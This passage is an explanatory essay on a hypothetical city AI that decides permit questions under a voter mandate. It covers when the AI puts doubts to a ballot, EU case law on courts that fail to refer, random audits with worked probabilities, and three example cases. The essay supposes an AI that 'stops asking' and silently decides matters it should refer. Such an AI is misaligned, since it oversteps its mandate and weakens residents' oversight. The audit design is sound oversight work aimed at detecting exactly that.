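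Few residents could answer that in dollars, but they can vote on a limit of four questions a year, a list of matters that always need a vote, and the number of objections that forces one. The mandate should include these choices and a date for reviewing them, so that an independent clerk can apply them. Over time, the limit will also show how much a question must be worth to reach the ballot. If the fourth question on the ballot was worth 450,000 dollars and the fifth, which missed it, was worth 400,000, residents can decide whether to keep leaving questions of that size to the AI.

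### Catching an AI that refers too little

EU law can make a state pay damages when its top court gets EU law wrong, and a wrongful failure to refer is one factor in deciding whether it must. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Liability for infringement of EU law* (2026) describes two judgments from 8 September. In one, a Romanian farmer had lost a claim for agricultural aid after a court refused to refer his case. The Court of Justice held that a failure to refer can make the state liable only if the national court also broke a rule meant to give individuals rights, but the rules on measuring the farmer's fields protected only the EU's finances.

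The other case involved workers whom the Portuguese airline Air Atlantis dismissed in 1993. Portugal's Supreme Court ruled against them in 2009 without referring the question to the Court of Justice. Thirty-three years after the dismissals, the Court of Justice found that earlier case law had pointed to the right answer and that the Supreme Court must have known of a pending case on the same point. It treated the failure to refer as a further sign of a serious breach but left the final decision to the Portuguese courts.

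A city can't wait that long to find out that its AI has stopped asking. Compensation would also miss the silent choices that cost nobody any money.

A random audit is faster. The clerk picks some of the AI's silent decisions after the AI has made them, and reviewers judge each one without seeing the AI's reasons at first. If 5% of silent decisions were misreadings, a check of 60 would find at least one with probability

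$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95.$$

On average the audit would find three. At an hour per case, it would take 60 hours of work, compared with the 10,000 hours that voters would spend on a single referral.

Rarer misreadings take more checks to find. If only 1% of decisions were misreadings, 60 checks would have a 45% chance of finding at least one, and the city would need 299 checks for a 95% chance. The rate depends on which decisions the clerk samples. Suppose one decision in five is doubtful and the AI misreads 5% of those, so that 1% of all decisions are misreadings. If the clerk samples only the doubts that the AI recorded, 60 checks are enough, but the sample will miss cases where the AI failed to notice a doubt. Sampling from all 2,000 decisions would cover those cases but require about 300 checks.

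Reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognise only half of the misreadings, the chance that 60 checks reveal at least one falls from 95% to 78%. If they also object to 5% of the correct decisions, they will raise about three false alarms, as many as the real errors among the 60. A second group should therefore review each objection before the city acts on it. The reviewers should also judge separately whether the AI read the mandate correctly and whether it should have asked.

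A random sample of the decisions the AI made without asking is as likely to include one about a busker's hat as one about a lease. The clerk can correct this by checking every such decision above a certain value and sampling the rest. If the audit confirms that the AI has been deciding a certain kind of doubt when it should have asked, the city can make that kind of doubt a listed matter.

### The rule applied to three doubts

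A city could combine the three kinds of rule in this order:

1. If the answer wouldn't change what the AI does, or an earlier vote has settled the point, the AI acts and records the reason.
2. If the matter is on the city's list, it goes on the next ballot. Until then the AI does nothing that it can't reverse.
3. The AI groups any other doubt with similar ones. If an answer for the whole group is worth more than the vote costs, the clerk ranks it against the year's other candidates, and the best ones fill the places that listed matters leave free.
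4. If a doubt misses the ballot but could have been the subject of rival campaigns, the AI publishes its reading and invites objections.
5. The AI decides the rest and records a specific reason for each.

The voters decide whether event organisers may charge for entry. This question isn't on the list, but it affects 500 applications, and an early answer is worth about 700,000 dollars. A one-summer trial of the night market removes the cost of delay, which reduces the cost of the vote from 354,000 dollars to about 235,000. The clerk's question covers concerts, charity runs and markets, and leaves moorings for later.

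For the delivery robots, the AI discloses its reading. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that residents would accept them, and a wrong decision would cost 300,000 dollars. Asking residents would save an expected 90,000 dollars, too little to justify a vote. But people could easily have campaigned for or against robots, and the city has never considered them, so the AI grants a six-month permit, explains that it is unclear whether "all" in the mandate includes machines, and puts the question on the ballot if 1,000 residents object.

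The AI decides about the busker's hat itself. It is only 85% sure that the mandate allows one, but a mistake would do almost no harm and the AI can correct it the next day. It allows the hat and records that "open" doesn't clearly cover voluntary payments, so the clerk can find the decision in an audit. If 40 buskers with amplifiers apply the following summer, the AI has to group their applications and recalculate the value of an answer.
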